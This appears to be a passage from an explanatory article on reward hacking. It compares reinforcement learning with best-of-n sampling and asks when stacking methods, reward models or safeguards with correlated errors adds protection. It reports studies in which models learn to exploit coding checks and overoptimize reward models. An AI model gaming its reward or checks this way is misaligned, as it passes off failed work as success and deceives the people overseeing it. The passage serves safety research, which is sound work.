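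Reinforcement learning also carries behavior from one prompt to another. If a model finds an exploit on one coding problem, the update can make the same exploit more likely on problems where it had never appeared. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so it can't show this. Deng and colleagues found that a higher hacking rate in the starting model didn't necessarily mean hacking started earlier. Their simulator predicted onset much better by combining samples from the starting model with information from ten runs of a smaller model. It predicted the median onset on new recipes to within 11%, and using it to choose prompt orders delayed hacking by 97%.

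A failure under best-of-n is a good warning about RLHF, but finding no failure is only weak evidence that RLHF is safe. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a selector model to choose between candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. A judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, with no significant increase over ordinary sampling. Reinforcement learning could still produce reward hacking on the same tasks, because it would optimize the final check directly, while the selector judged only apparent progress. Similarly, Coste and colleagues found that PPO overoptimized reward ensembles that had passed a best-of-12,500 test.

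### Whether mixing methods adds protection

Adding a second method that uses the same reward can make a failure worse. Suppose RLHF has raised the probability of a flawed response to 20% because the reward model overrates it. Applying best-of-4 to the RLHF policy with the same reward model returns the flawed response 59% of the time. With a different reward model that always ranks the flawed response last, best-of-4 returns it 0.16% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that best-of-n combines easily with PPO or DPO but amplifies any error in the reward model.

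Combining methods helps against failures that only one of them has. Stylianou and colleagues got their best results by training first with GRPO, which taught the model the format, and then with DPO, which refined its choice of coordinates. But both stages took their reward from the same map of listeners' preferences, so an error in that map would have affected both.

For shared failures, what matters is how independent the rewards are. Wang and colleagues work out a simple case with m scorers that are equally reliable and must choose between two answers. If each scorer's margin for the right answer has an average of 1, a standard deviation of σ, and a correlation of η with every other scorer's margin, the best combination is right with probability

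Φ( √( m / ( σ² · (1 + η(m − 1)) ) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time and five independent scorers 99%. If η is 0.5, five scorers are right 90% of the time, and no number of them can exceed 92%.

Using a reward model from another company may not make its errors much more independent. In a regression on 2,485 pairs of models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that when two models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only 2 percentage points, and more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. New comparisons from different judges, or a checker that tests the answer itself, would address the cause of shared errors more directly.

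A second policy also helps only if the system can recognize which answer is harmful or withhold both answers when they disagree. With such a check, a less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor techniques whose failures correlate little with those of other techniques, even if those techniques fail more often. For example, if two methods each fail on 10% of prompts and their failures have a correlation of 0.56, pairing them leaves 6% of prompts unprotected. Pairing one of them with an independent safeguard that fails on 20% leaves 2%.
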